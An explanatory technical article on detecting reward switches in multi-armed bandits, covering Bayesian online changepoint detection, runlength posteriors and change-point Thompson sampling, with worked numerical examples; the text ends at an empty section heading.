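# Detecting switches in bandit rewards with Bayesian runlength inference and particle resampling

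## Bandits whose rewards switch, and why the time since the last switch matters

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines can learn what each one pays only by playing it, but playing an uncertain machine means passing up the best one so far. An advertiser choosing a banner or a doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient faces the same trade-off. In the simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit, each arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability, called its reward rate, and 0 otherwise.

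The textbook bandit problem holds reward rates constant. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Trovò, Paladino and colleagues, 2020) lists cases where they change: a disease mutates and a treatment stops working, a new product enters a market and shifts the best price for an old one, or a free radio channel fills up because other users change their habits. After a switch, some of the agent's data reflects the old rates, but nothing in the data marks which part. One Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over the time since the last switch. The way the standard method fails shows why this is the quantity to track.

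### Thompson sampling, and what a switch does to it

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for two-armed problems in clinical trials. The agent's belief about an arm's rate θ is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, so the agent needs only two numbers per arm, α and β. Both start at 1, which makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. A success adds 1 to α, a failure adds 1 to β, and the counts of arms not played don't change. This is exact Bayesian updating, because a Beta belief combined with a 0-or-1 reward gives another Beta belief. The belief has mean α/(α+β) and narrows as α+β grows.

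The agent draws one success rate per arm from these Beta posteriors and plays the arm with the highest draw. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, stress that the draw is a plausible success rate, not a plausible reward. The agent therefore plays each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the data.

Suppose arm A has 800 successes and 200 failures, so its posterior is Beta(801, 201), with mean 0.80. Arm B has 5 successes and 5 failures, so its posterior is Beta(6, 6), with mean 0.5 and a much wider spread. A draw from B's posterior exceeds a draw from A's about once in eighty steps. If the rates never change, this is sensible, since B gets an occasional trial and little reward is lost.

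Now let A's rate fall to 0.2 while B's stays at 0.5. A hundred further plays of A bring, on average, 20 successes and 80 failures. The posterior becomes Beta(821, 281), whose mean is about 0.745, far above the true rate of 0.2. At this point the agent's sample for B exceeds its sample for A on about 4% of steps. A's posterior mean falls to 0.5 only after 1,000 plays at the new rate, and by then the agent has lost about 300 successes compared with playing B. The delay grows in proportion to the number of plays of A before the switch.

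An agent also loses reward when a neglected arm improves. Suppose A holds at 0.8 and B jumps to 0.95. The agent tries B about once in eighty steps, so it takes about that long to get its first evidence of the change, and B's five old failures then pull down its average. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, call this effect belief inertia. One of their proofs concerns ε-greedy, which plays the arm with the highest average except on a fixed share ε of steps, when it plays a random arm. One arm always pays 1/2, while a second pays nothing until halfway through, then pays 1 every time. The agent must see as many ones from the second arm as it has seen zeros before that arm's average reaches 1/2. Over T steps the loss is at least T/8 for every choice of ε. They do not treat Thompson sampling, but new counts must outweigh old ones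 there in the same way.

### The switching model

*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (Mellor and Shapiro, 2013) sets out the model that the rest of the algorithms here assume. At each step, the reward rate switches with probability γ, called the switching rate, and otherwise stays the same. When it switches, it takes a new value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independent of the old one. The gaps between switches average 1/γ steps, and the chance of a switch doesn't depend on the time since the last one. In the paper's simulations, γ was one in ten thousand and a run lasted a million steps, which gives about a hundred switches per run. Many of these matter little, because a uniform redraw changes the rate by 1/3 on average, sometimes by almost nothing, and may well leave the same arm best.

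Under global switching, all arms redraw their reward rates at the same moment. Under per-arm switching, each arm switches independently, so with K arms at least one switches on roughly a fraction Kγ of steps. The two forms differ mostly in what the agent can infer about one arm from another. Under global switching, a bad streak on arm A is also a reason to doubt what the agent has learned about arm B, even if it has not pulled B for a long time, whereas under per-arm switching the streak is no evidence about B.

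The third equation in the original paper attaches the hazard function h(t), its switching probability, to the wrong branch. In that equation, the old rate survives with probability h(t) and a new one arrives with probability 1 − h(t). The paper's own algorithm does the reverse, multiplying the weight of a continuing run by 1 − γ and that of a fresh run by γ. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) also defines the hazard function as the probability that a change occurs. Simulating the equation as printed, with h set to one in ten thousand, would redraw the rates on nearly every step.

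Scoring an agent in such a world needs some care. Regret is the expected reward lost against a benchmark, and Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, measure it against whichever arm is best at each moment:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*_t - \mu_{a_t,t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*_t$ is the highest reward rate at step t and $\mu_{a_t,t}$ is the rate of the arm the agent played. Measuring regret against the best single arm in hindsight would be too lenient. Suppose A's reward rate is 0.8 for 1,000 steps and 0.2 for the next 1,000, while B's is 0.5 throughout. Always playing either arm earns 1,000 on average, so an agent that stayed with A and never noticed the switch would have no regret by that standard. An agent that moved from A to B at the right moment would have earned 1,300 on average. Mellor and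 Shapiro mostly report a slightly different measure, the number of steps on which the agent played an arm that was not the best. Playing an arm with a rate of 0.79 when the best rate is 0.80 adds 1 to that count but only 0.01 to regret.

### What the agent would do if it knew

The runlength is the number of steps since the last switch. If the agent knew that A had switched 100 plays ago and B had never switched, it could drop A's first thousand rewards and restart A from Beta(1, 1), the correct belief about a rate just redrawn uniformly. The hundred plays since then give Beta(21, 81), with mean 0.21. B's sampled rate is now higher than A's about 98% of the time, compared with 4% when the agent uses the full history. Even ten plays after the switch, with 2 successes and 8 failures, the estimate for A is 0.25 from the fresh count and 0.79 from the full count.

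Under global switching, the same information would also erase B's record. B would go back to Beta(1, 1) and win the draw about 79% of the time, because a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 usually exceeds 0.2 or so.

So a known runlength turns the switching problem back into the ordinary one, with the start date moved. As Mellor and Shapiro put it, the agent could then do the same update as in the standard Bernoulli case. In practice nobody tells the agent the runlength, and it has to treat it as one more unknown and average over it:

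$$P(\theta \mid D) = \sum_{r} P(\theta \mid D, r)\, P(r \mid D)$$

D is everything observed so far, and r ranges over the possible runlengths. The first factor depends only on Beta counts over the last r steps. The second is the runlength posterior, which a simple recursion updates after each reward.

### Forgetting at a fixed speed

There are cheaper remedies that never ask when the last switch was. One is the sliding window. Trovò and colleagues run Thompson sampling with Beta counts built only from the last τ steps. Another is discounting, in which the agent shrinks its old counts a little at every step. In the version of Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, every arm's success and failure tallies shrink by a factor d below 1, and the played arm then adds its new reward. An unplayed arm keeps almost the same mean while its posterior widens, which makes the agent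 more likely to look at it again. Russo and colleagues reach the same rule by another route, pulling the counts back toward a reference Beta distribution at each step. (Papers on discounting tend to use the letter γ for d, or for 1 − d. Neither is the switching rate.)

The table continues the example of arm A, assuming that the agent plays it at every step. The middle column gives the posterior's standard deviation just before the switch, when a smaller value is better. The last column gives the estimated reward rate 100 plays after the true rate drops from 0.8 to 0.2.

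| Data the agent uses | Spread before the switch | Estimate 100 plays after |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.013 | 0.75 |
| Window of 500 steps | 0.018 | 0.68 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.42 |
| Window of 100 steps | 0.040 | 0.21 |
| Known runlength | 0.013 | 0.21 |

The agent with the short window reacts to a switch as well as one that knows the runlength, but discarding older data hurts its choices even when the rewards are stable. Its belief about A is three times as wide as necessary. Worse, after 100 steps without playing B, it has no data left on B, and B's draw then beats A's about 21% of the time. The agent therefore keeps trying B needlessly in a stable world, however much it once knew about B.

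*Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) gives a bound with two terms that depend on the window length τ. As τ grows, the window holds misleading data for more steps, but the loss from learning from few samples shrinks. The best τ therefore depends on how often switches occur. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2025), which uses Gaussian rather than Beta posteriors, sets the window in proportion to $\sqrt{T/B}\,\log T$, where B is the number of switches over the whole horizon T. The agent must know both numbers before it starts, and it uses the same window whether the rewards stay fixed for 50,000 steps or switch three times in quick succession. For the sliding-window version of UCB, a rule that plays the arm with the highest average plus a bonus for uncertainty, Mendelson and Tadmor prove that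 no choice of window removes the problem in the worst case.

How much a short memory helps or hurts depends heavily on the environment. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) compares a form of Thompson sampling that keeps its full history with one that can rely on a short memory of about 200 rounds as soon as recent rewards look out of line. When the rates never changed, the short-memory policy had about two and a half times the regret per step (0.029 against 0.012). It did better on reward sequences modelled on earlier papers (0.141 against 0.216), but slightly worse on the largest set, of 16,380 changing environments (0.054 against 0.049). So changing rates alone are not enough to make a short memory better. The paper's own policy, which waits for statistical evidence of a change before it uses the short memory, matched full history when the rates were stable,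 had the lowest regret of the three on the large set (0.039), and came second on the modelled sequences.

A runlength posterior also makes forgetting depend on the evidence, but without a threshold that the evidence has to cross. While rewards stay consistent with the old rates, the posterior puts most of its weight on long runlengths, and the agent's beliefs stay as narrow as the full history allows. When an arm that used to give rewards starts failing, weight moves to short runlengths by an amount that depends on how surprising the failures are, and the old data influence the agent's draws correspondingly less. The agent still has to assume that the rates jump rather than drift, and it needs a value for γ or a way to learn one. But γ describes how often the rates switch, and the amount of data the agent discards at any moment also depends on the rewards.

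## Computing the runlength posterior exactly

If the agent plays the same arm at every step, the data form one stream of rewards $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each 0 or 1. After $t$ rewards, the runlength can be anything from 0 to $t$, and the goal is to compute a probability for each value. Adams and MacKay showed how to do this exactly. Fearnhead and Liu did so independently in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, with slightly different bookkeeping.

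In Adams and MacKay's version, the runlength $r_t$ is the number of rewards, up to and including $x_t$, that came from the same rate as the next reward, $x_{t+1}$. So $r_t = 0$ means that the rate has switched since $x_t$ and the agent has not yet seen a reward from the new rate. This convention leads to a property of the method that people have misread.

### The recursion, line by line

Suppose the agent already has a weight for every possible $r_{t-1}$, and the reward $x_t$ arrives. Write $x_{1:t}$ for the first t rewards. The agent needs $J_t(r)$, the joint probability that the new runlength is r and that all the rewards so far came out as they did. With s for the previous runlength:

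$$\begin{aligned}
J_t(r) &= \sum_{s} P(r_t = r,\; r_{t-1} = s,\; x_{1:t}) \\
&= \sum_{s} J_{t-1}(s)\; P(r_t = r,\; x_t \mid r_{t-1} = s,\; x_{1:t-1}) \\
&= \sum_{s} J_{t-1}(s)\; P(x_t \mid \text{the } s \text{ rewards before it})\; P(r_t = r \mid r_{t-1} = s)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line sums over every possible value of the previous runlength. The middle line separates what the agent knew before $x_t$ from what happens at step t. Both lines follow from the rules of probability, so they hold for any model.

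The bottom line is where the switching model comes in, and it relies on two assumptions. One is that the chance of a switch after $x_t$ depends on the runlength at most, and not on the rewards. The other is that if the current run contains s rewards, then anything older is irrelevant to $x_t$, because it came from a different rate drawn independently. (At this point Mellor and Shapiro mention only the assumption about the switch. They need the other one as soon as they compute a prediction from one hypothesis's own counts.)

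The first of the three factors is the result of the previous step. The second is the probability of the observed reward under a given hypothesis. With Beta counts α and β, this is α/(α+β) for a reward of 1 and β/(α+β) for a reward of 0. The third is γ if the runlength drops to 0 and 1 − γ if it grows by one, the only two possible changes.

Let $w_{t-1}(r)$ be the weight of runlength r before the reward and $\pi_t(r)$ the chance that this hypothesis gave to the reward. One step of the algorithm is then:

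$$\begin{aligned}
Z_t &= \sum_r \pi_t(r)\, w_{t-1}(r) \\
w_t(r+1) &= (1-\gamma)\,\pi_t(r)\, w_{t-1}(r)\,/\,Z_t \\
w_t(0) &= \gamma \sum_r \pi_t(r)\, w_{t-1}(r)\,/\,Z_t
\end{aligned}$$

The agent multiplies each runlength's weight by the probability of the observed reward under that runlength. It moves a share 1 − γ of each product to the next runlength up and sums the remaining γ shares to get the new weight at runlength zero. It then divides the new weights by $Z_t$ so that they sum to 1.

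Then the agent updates the counts. Runlength r + 1 takes both counts from runlength r and adds the new reward to one of them. The other count carries over unchanged, which Mellor and Shapiro's pseudocode leaves implicit. Runlength zero starts at Beta(1, 1). The agent has to compute the reward's likelihood from the old counts before adding the reward to them. Otherwise each hypothesis would already include the reward it is supposed to predict, and an empty run would assign probability 2/3 to whichever reward arrived, instead of 1/2.

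Adams and MacKay carry the joint probabilities forward and divide by their sum only when they want the posterior. This fails on long reward sequences. If each reward is about as predictable as a coin flip, the joint probability halves every step, and after about 1,075 steps it is too small for a standard floating-point number. Mellor and Shapiro avoid this by normalising at every step, which doesn't change the posterior because only the ratios between weights matter.

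### Why this is called message passing

The computation can be laid out on a grid with one column per step and one row per runlength. Each cell sends its probability to two cells in the next column, the one a row up and the one at the bottom. Adams and MacKay call the grid a trellis and the procedure message passing. The message is the number $J_{t-1}(s)$, which, together with the counts for that runlength, contains all the information about the past needed to compute the next column.

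After each reward a switch either happened or didn't, so t rewards allow $2^t$ switching histories, which is 16 after four rewards and about $10^{30}$ after a hundred. But the next reward depends only on when the latest switch happened, so the agent can permanently merge histories that share that time by adding their probabilities. That leaves five runlengths after four rewards and 101 after a hundred. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (Gundersen, Cai, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes the recursion as essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and generates the data. Here the unseen state is the runlength. The list of runlengths still grows by one with each reward, which increases the work per step, so practical versions prune the list.

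### The hazard function and the starting conditions

A constant γ is a special case. Adams and MacKay begin with any distribution $P_{\text{gap}}(g)$ over the length g of a run, and convert it into a hazard function:

$$H(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{gap}}(g=\tau)}{\sum_{k=\tau}^{\infty} P_{\text{gap}}(g=k)}$$

The hazard $H(\tau)$ is the probability that a run ends at length τ, given that it has reached that length. For example, if runs are equally likely to last any number of steps from 1 to 10, the hazard is 1/10 at length 1, 1/2 at length 9 and 1 at length 10. In the recursion, the reward $x_t$ brings the current run to length $r_{t-1}+1$, so $H(r_{t-1}+1)$ replaces γ and $1 - H(r_{t-1}+1)$ replaces 1 − γ.

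The hazard is constant when run lengths follow a geometric distribution, $P_{\text{gap}}(\tau) = \gamma(1-\gamma)^{\tau-1}$. The sum in the denominator is then $(1-\gamma)^{\tau-1}$, so the ratio is γ at every length, as the switching model assumes. Adams and MacKay write this constant as 1/λ, where λ is the average run length. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, mentions the negative binomial distribution as an alternative for run lengths that are over-dispersed (more widely scattered than the simpler prior allows).

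The boxed algorithm in Adams and MacKay's paper is wrong for a hazard that varies with runlength. Their equation for the switch uses $H(r_{t-1}+1)$, but the algorithm uses $H(r_{t-1})$. The two are identical when the hazard is constant. In the 1-to-10 example, the algorithm as printed would make every run one step too long, so no run would end after one reward and some would reach 11. Zheng and Mak (2025) keep the r + 1 throughout in *BLAST*, a method for spotting sudden changes in camera images.

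To start the recursion, the agent puts all the weight on $r_0 = 0$ if a new run begins just before the first reward. Adams and MacKay give the example of watching a game from the start, and Mellor and Shapiro's bandit algorithms also begin this way. If the agent joins a process already under way, the starting weight of runlength τ is proportional to the chance that a run lasts longer than τ. For a bandit with a constant switching rate, the choice of starting weights does not affect the agent's predictions at any step, because before any rewards the agent has the same Beta(1, 1) counts for every runlength, and every run is equally likely to end.

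### Four rewards, worked through

Suppose γ = 0.1 and one arm gives rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. This γ is far higher than in a realistic problem, but it makes the changes in the weights easy to see. The agent starts with Beta(1, 1) counts and all its weight on runlength zero.

Under that single hypothesis, the first reward has probability 1/2. Runlength 1, with counts Beta(2, 1), then has weight 0.9, and runlength 0 has weight 0.1. The second reward is also 1, which has probability 2/3 under runlength 1 and 1/2 under runlength 0. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, which sum to 0.65. After dividing each product by 0.65 and applying the 0.9/0.1 split again, runlength 2 has weight 0.831, runlength 1 has 0.069 and runlength 0 has 0.1.

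Under the longest run, which has Beta(3, 1) counts, the first 0 had a probability of only 1/4, compared with 1/2 under the empty run. The weights after each reward are as follows.

| After reward | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (a 1) | 0.100 | 0.900 | | | |
| 2nd (a 1) | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.831 | | |
| 3rd (a 0) | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.074 | 0.666 | |
| 4th (a 0) | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.521 |

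The calculation behind the bottom row looks like this.

| Runlength before | Counts | Weight | Chance given to a 0 | Product | Runlength after | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.266 | 4 | 0.521 |
| 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.074 | 0.500 | 0.037 | 3 | 0.072 |
| 1 | Beta(1, 2) | 0.160 | 0.667 | 0.107 | 2 | 0.209 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.098 |

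The products sum to 0.460. Each new weight is 0.9 times the product, divided by 0.460, and runlength 0 collects the remaining tenth.

The bump at runlength 2 corresponds to a switch between the two 1s and the two 0s. It has roughly three times the weight of a switch one step earlier and twice that of a switch one step later. The posterior probability of no switch is still slightly above one half, which seems right after four rewards, since an arm with a fixed rate of 0.5 produces two 1s and then two 0s fairly often.

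The agent estimates the rate by averaging the Beta means of the five hypotheses, using the new weights. From the longest run to the empty one, the means are 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.333 and 0.5, and their weighted average is 0.424. An agent that ignored switches would have a Beta(3, 3) posterior and estimate 0.5.

If the 0s keep coming, the bump grows. After five 0s in a row, seven rewards in all, the hypothesis that the switch came right after the two 1s has weight 0.288 and overtakes the full history, which has 0.256. Without ever declaring that a switch has happened, the agent now estimates 0.258, compared with 0.333 for an agent that ignores switches.

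### Why runlength zero never moves

In the example, the r = 0 column is 0.100 in every row. This is because the recursion computes the weight of runlength zero as γ times a sum, divided by $Z_t$, and that sum is $Z_t$. The weight therefore equals γ for any data.

The agent scores $x_t$ under the old runs and then allows for a switch after it, so $x_t$ carries no information about whether that switch happened. The first evidence of the switch is the next reward, which raises the weight of runlength 1. In the example, that weight rose from 0.069 to 0.160 when the first 0 arrived. With no evidence either way, it would have been 0.09. So the posterior reacts as soon as there is evidence, but a switch shows up only as weight on runlengths of 1 or more.

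Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, derived this property while auditing a detector from earlier versions of the same paper. Those versions defined the anomaly score as the probability of runlength zero, which could not have detected anything, although the code actually used the total weight of runlengths up to 5. Youssef also checked the property numerically with a switching rate of 0.001, and the weight of runlength zero stayed at 0.001 even when the data suddenly shifted by six standard deviations.

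In the same code, the property failed once the stream reached 500 records, because the program dropped runlengths beyond a maximum before it normalised. The weight of runlength zero then averaged 0.011 and at times reached 1. This is probably because the longest run often holds almost all the weight, so when the program deletes it, normalising scales up the remaining weights, including that of runlength zero. A weight at runlength zero that differs from γ is therefore a useful sign of a bug or careless truncation.

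The misreading is easy to find elsewhere. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes the weight of runlength zero as the probability of a switch at step t, and says the runlength drops to zero when this probability gets close to one. Adams and MacKay's own wording may have encouraged this. They tested the method on well-drilling measurements and remarked that the drops to runlength zero in their plot match the abrupt changes in the data. But they used a constant hazard of 1/250 in that test, so the weight at exactly zero must have been 0.004 at every step. The drops in the plot end at runlengths just above zero.

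If the hazard varies with the age of the run, the weight of runlength zero can change. It equals the hazard averaged over the agent's beliefs about the current run's age, so it rises when the agent infers from the data that the run has reached an age at which runs tend to end. It can't exceed the highest value of the hazard.

### Fearnhead and Liu's indexing

Fearnhead and Liu track $C_t$, the time of the latest switch before step t, with $C_t = 0$ if there hasn't been one. When $C_t = j$, the current run began with reward j + 1 and contains t − j rewards. The run always contains at least one reward, so no value of $C_t$ corresponds to the empty run. Ross uses the same convention.

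They also put the two operations in the opposite order. The possible switch comes first, and the agent scores the new reward afterwards, under the run it belongs to. With a constant switching rate the update is:

$$P(C_{t+1}=j \mid x_{1:t+1}) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\; p_j(x_{t+1})\; P(C_t=j \mid x_{1:t}) & \text{if } j<t \\ \gamma\; p_t(x_{t+1}) & \text{if } j=t \end{cases}$$

Here $p_j(x_{t+1})$ is the probability of the new reward if the current run began just after reward j. If j = t, the new reward is the first in the run, so the prediction comes from the prior alone and is 1/2. Fearnhead and Liu write the switch probability in terms of G(l), the probability that a run lasts at most l steps. For a run of length l, it is [G(l) − G(l−1)] / [1 − G(l−1)], which equals H(l). They compute $p_j$ by dividing the probability of all the rewards in the run, including the new one, by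 the probability of the rewards without it. For a run of s successes and f failures, this ratio is (s+1)/(s+f+2) for a new success, which is the mean of the Beta posterior.

In this version the weight of the newest run does respond to the data. In the four-reward example it starts from 0.1 each time, and ends at 0.077 after the second 1, 0.178 after the first 0 and 0.109 after the second 0. Side by side, the two posteriors after four rewards are:

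| Rewards in the current run | Adams and MacKay | Fearnhead and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Last three | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| Last two | 0.209 | 0.232 |
| Last one | 0.098 | 0.109 |
| None yet | 0.100 | not possible |

Multiplying the right-hand column by 0.9 and assigning the remaining 0.1 to an empty run gives the middle column. The two methods therefore differ only in whether they report the posterior before or after the next possible switch. The right-hand column gives a mean of 0.416 for the rate that produced the fourth reward. A bandit agent choosing its next play needs the rate for the fifth reward, because the rate may have switched after the fourth. Both methods estimate that rate as 0.424.

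Later papers mix the labels. Mellor and Shapiro use Adams and MacKay's order but number the runlength one step later, because they want the value that the agent holds when it chooses at step t. Like Fearnhead and Liu, Gundersen and colleagues and Zheng and Mak score the new datum under the new run, but they use runlengths, so their runlength zero is a run of exactly one datum. Combining formulas from different papers can therefore cause errors. If the agent takes its weights from this last scheme but its counts from Adams and MacKay's, where runlength r means r rewards, the estimate in the example is 0.383 instead of 0.424, and nothing in the output would look wrong. *Non-stationary coin tosses* (gerdm, 2024) works out the version for 0-or-1 data in detail that is easy to turn into code, but when stating the model it swaps the probabilities of growth and of a switch, which the recursion below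 gives correctly.

Fearnhead and Liu's states also make it simple to recover a whole switching history. The program draws a value of $C_t$ from the latest posterior, say 40, then draws from the posterior stored at step 40, and continues until it draws 0. This requires storing every past posterior, and a bandit agent has no use for the older switches.

### Why choosing the arms doesn't spoil the inference

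A bandit agent chooses which rewards it sees based on earlier rewards, and this makes many familiar statistics unreliable. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) describes two identical arms, one of which gets low rewards early on by chance. The algorithm then plays that arm less, so its average stays too low while the other arm's average becomes more accurate. In one of the paper's settings, a standard test that should find a false difference 5% of the time found one 10.8% of the time.

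The runlength posterior is immune to this. The probability of everything that happened under a given hypothesis is a product of two kinds of factor, the chance that the agent chose each arm and the chance of each reward from the arm it chose (together with the switch probabilities):

$$P(\text{history}, r) = \Big[\prod_t P(a_t \mid \text{history before } t)\Big] \times P(\text{rewards}, r \mid \text{arms played})$$

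The agent doesn't know the runlength or the reward rates. It chooses arms using only the recorded history and its own random draws, so the bracket has the same value under every hypothesis and cancels when the agent normalises the weights. The agent should therefore draw the same conclusion from arm A's reward whether it had a 99% or a 50% chance of playing A.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, contains a proof that, for fixed reward rates, any two algorithms that could have produced a given history must reach the same posterior from it. The proof uses only the fact that the choices depend on the history and the rewards on the chosen arm, so it also holds for rates that switch, as long as the agent's choices don't cause the switches. Li and colleagues use the same cancellation of choice probabilities to show that a likelihood ratio keeps its usual form whichever algorithm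 collected the data. The cancellation would fail if a person with outside knowledge sometimes overrode the agent, since that person's choices would be evidence about the rates.

The textbook also warns that the result fails for an agent that conditions on only some of the rounds. Suppose an algorithm plays arm A in round 2 only if its play in round 1 paid off. Someone who sees only round 2 can then learn something about round 1 from the fact that A was played. Runlength hypotheses avoid this problem, even though each uses only the last r rewards, because the earlier rounds are known and, under the hypothesis, irrelevant, since they came from rates that no longer apply. A sliding window has no such justification, so its Beta counts only approximate a posterior unless a switch happened to fall at the window's edge.

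### What the method needs

The recursion evaluates one prediction per hypothesis per step, so it is practical only if each prediction takes little compute. With Beta counts, each prediction is a single division. More generally, Adams and MacKay's scheme suits any model whose prior and posterior have the same form, so that a few running totals summarise a run. They changed the model without changing the rest of the algorithm, using a shifting average for the drilling data, a shifting variance for daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and a shifting rate for British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. For other models, Fearnhead and Liu use numerical integration, which they consider feasible when only a few parameters need it.

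The other requirement, independence across switches, is the more restrictive of the two for a bandit. After a switch, the agent treats the arm as if it had never seen it. If the rate has only dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, or returned to an earlier value, the agent discards data that would have helped.

The recursion can handle some structure of this kind if the state carries more information. Ross deals with processes that go wrong and may later recover, such as the performance of a hospital that has to stay open while its managers fix a problem. Ross's version tracks the time of the last change and whether the current regime is normal, and each regime can have its own hazard. It scores data from normal periods against a fixed reference distribution learned in advance, so it doesn't have to relearn what normal performance looks like when a hospital recovers.

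## Choosing an arm when all arms switch together

The recursion above tracks the rewards of a single arm. When several arms switch together, the agent still needs only one runlength posterior, because a switch redraws every arm's reward rate at once. Mellor and Shapiro call the resulting algorithm Global Change-Point Thompson Sampling (Global-CTS).

For each possible runlength r, the agent stores a weight and a separate pair of Beta counts for every arm. An arm's counts cover only those of the last r plays that went to that arm. With K arms, N runlengths take N(2K + 1) numbers, so 500 runlengths and three arms take 3,500. One step of the algorithm goes like this:

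1. The agent picks one runlength at random, with probability equal to its weight.
2. For every arm, it draws a reward rate from the Beta counts stored with that runlength.
3. It plays the arm with the highest draw and sees the reward.
4. It updates the runlength weights with the recursion above, scoring the reward under the played arm's counts for each runlength.
5. It moves every arm's counts up to the next runlength and adds the reward to the played arm's counts only. Runlength zero gets Beta(1, 1) for all arms.

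The runlength drawn at the start of a step affects only that step's choice of arm. The agent then updates all the runlength hypotheses with the new reward, not just the one it drew, and draws a new runlength at the next step.

### Why the two-stage draw is exact

Thompson sampling needs a draw of all the arms' rates from the agent's full belief, which here is a weighted mixture over runlengths. The agent never has to compute the mixture. The chance that it picks runlength r and then draws the rates $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ is

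$$P(r \mid D)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} \text{Beta}(\theta_k;\, \alpha_{r,k}, \beta_{r,k}) = P(r, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K \mid D)$$

The product over arms is correct because the arms are independent given r. Each switch redraws each rate separately, and each reward depends only on the played arm. Summing this expression over r gives the overall probability of drawing those rates, which is the mixture itself. So the agent plays each arm with exactly the probability that it is the best arm at that moment.

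Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Thompson Sampling with a Mixture Prior*, use the same method for a bandit whose fixed rates come from one of several kinds of problem, when the agent doesn't know which kind. Their agent draws a kind and then draws rates for that kind. Their regret proof relies on the drawn kind and the true kind having the same distribution given the history. A drawn runlength has this property too, but their bound assumes that the hidden state never changes.

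All the arms should share one drawn runlength. Suppose that over 1,000 plays each, A has had a reward rate of about 0.8 and B about 0.7, and that the agent thinks it equally likely that the rates have just switched or have not. If they haven't, A almost always has the higher sampled rate. If they have, each arm has the higher sampled rate half the time. Overall, then, the agent should play B on 25% of steps. With a separate runlength draw for each arm, it would play B on about 35%, because half of its draws would pair an old rate with a new one, which can't happen under global switching.

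Thompson sampling can explore poorly even when its posterior draws are exact. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, and is replaced with probability 0.99 at each step. Thompson sampling tosses the second coin on at least 49.5% of steps, although what it learns will almost certainly be out of date by the next step. It earns at most 75 cents a step on average, while always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents. The paper lists change-point Thompson sampling among the affected variants.

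Liu and colleagues' example needs arms whose information loses its value at different speeds, which can't happen when all arms switch together. Their criticism still applies, because a Global-CTS agent with the same beliefs explores just as much whether runs last ten steps or ten thousand. Their alternative, predictive sampling, draws a possible sequence of future rewards instead of the current reward rates, then plays the arm with the highest expected reward given that sequence. If an arm's rewards soon stop being informative, its sampled estimates vary less and the agent explores it less.

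### A two-arm case

Every play updates the same runlength posterior, because each runlength hypothesis assigns a probability to the next reward from any arm. How much a play reveals about the runlength depends on the arm's record. If the agent has never played an arm, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1/2 under every runlength, so the first reward doesn't help distinguish between runlengths. An agent that mostly plays A may also miss a switch that makes B much better if A's rate barely changes, because A's rewards still fit the old counts.

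This example again uses γ = 0.1. The agent plays A and gets a 1, plays B and gets a 0, then plays A three more times and gets a 1 each time. After these five plays, the full history has weight 0.69. The agent then plays A twice more and gets a 0 both times. The last two columns show the chance of playing B next under Global-CTS and under ordinary Thompson sampling, which always uses the full history.

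| After | Chance of drawing the full history | Chance of drawing a runlength of 2 or less | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Global-CTS plays B | Ordinary Thompson sampling plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five plays | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 13% | 5% |
| First 0 from A | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 32% | 11% |
| Second 0 from A | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 49% | 17% |

The first 0 had probability 1/6 under the full history and 1/2 under the empty run, so weight moved towards short runlengths. After the second 0, the most likely runlength was 2, which covers only the two 0s. Its weight was 0.300, compared with 0.296 for the full history.

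The estimate for B rises from 0.38 to 0.45, although the agent has not played B in the meantime, because short runlengths reset B to Beta(1, 1). The standard deviation of the belief also rises, from 0.20 to 0.25 for A and from 0.26 to 0.28 for B. The increase would be much larger for an arm with a long record, since the standard deviation is 0.29 under an empty run but only 0.013 after 1,000 plays at 0.8.

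### How surprise shortens the runlength

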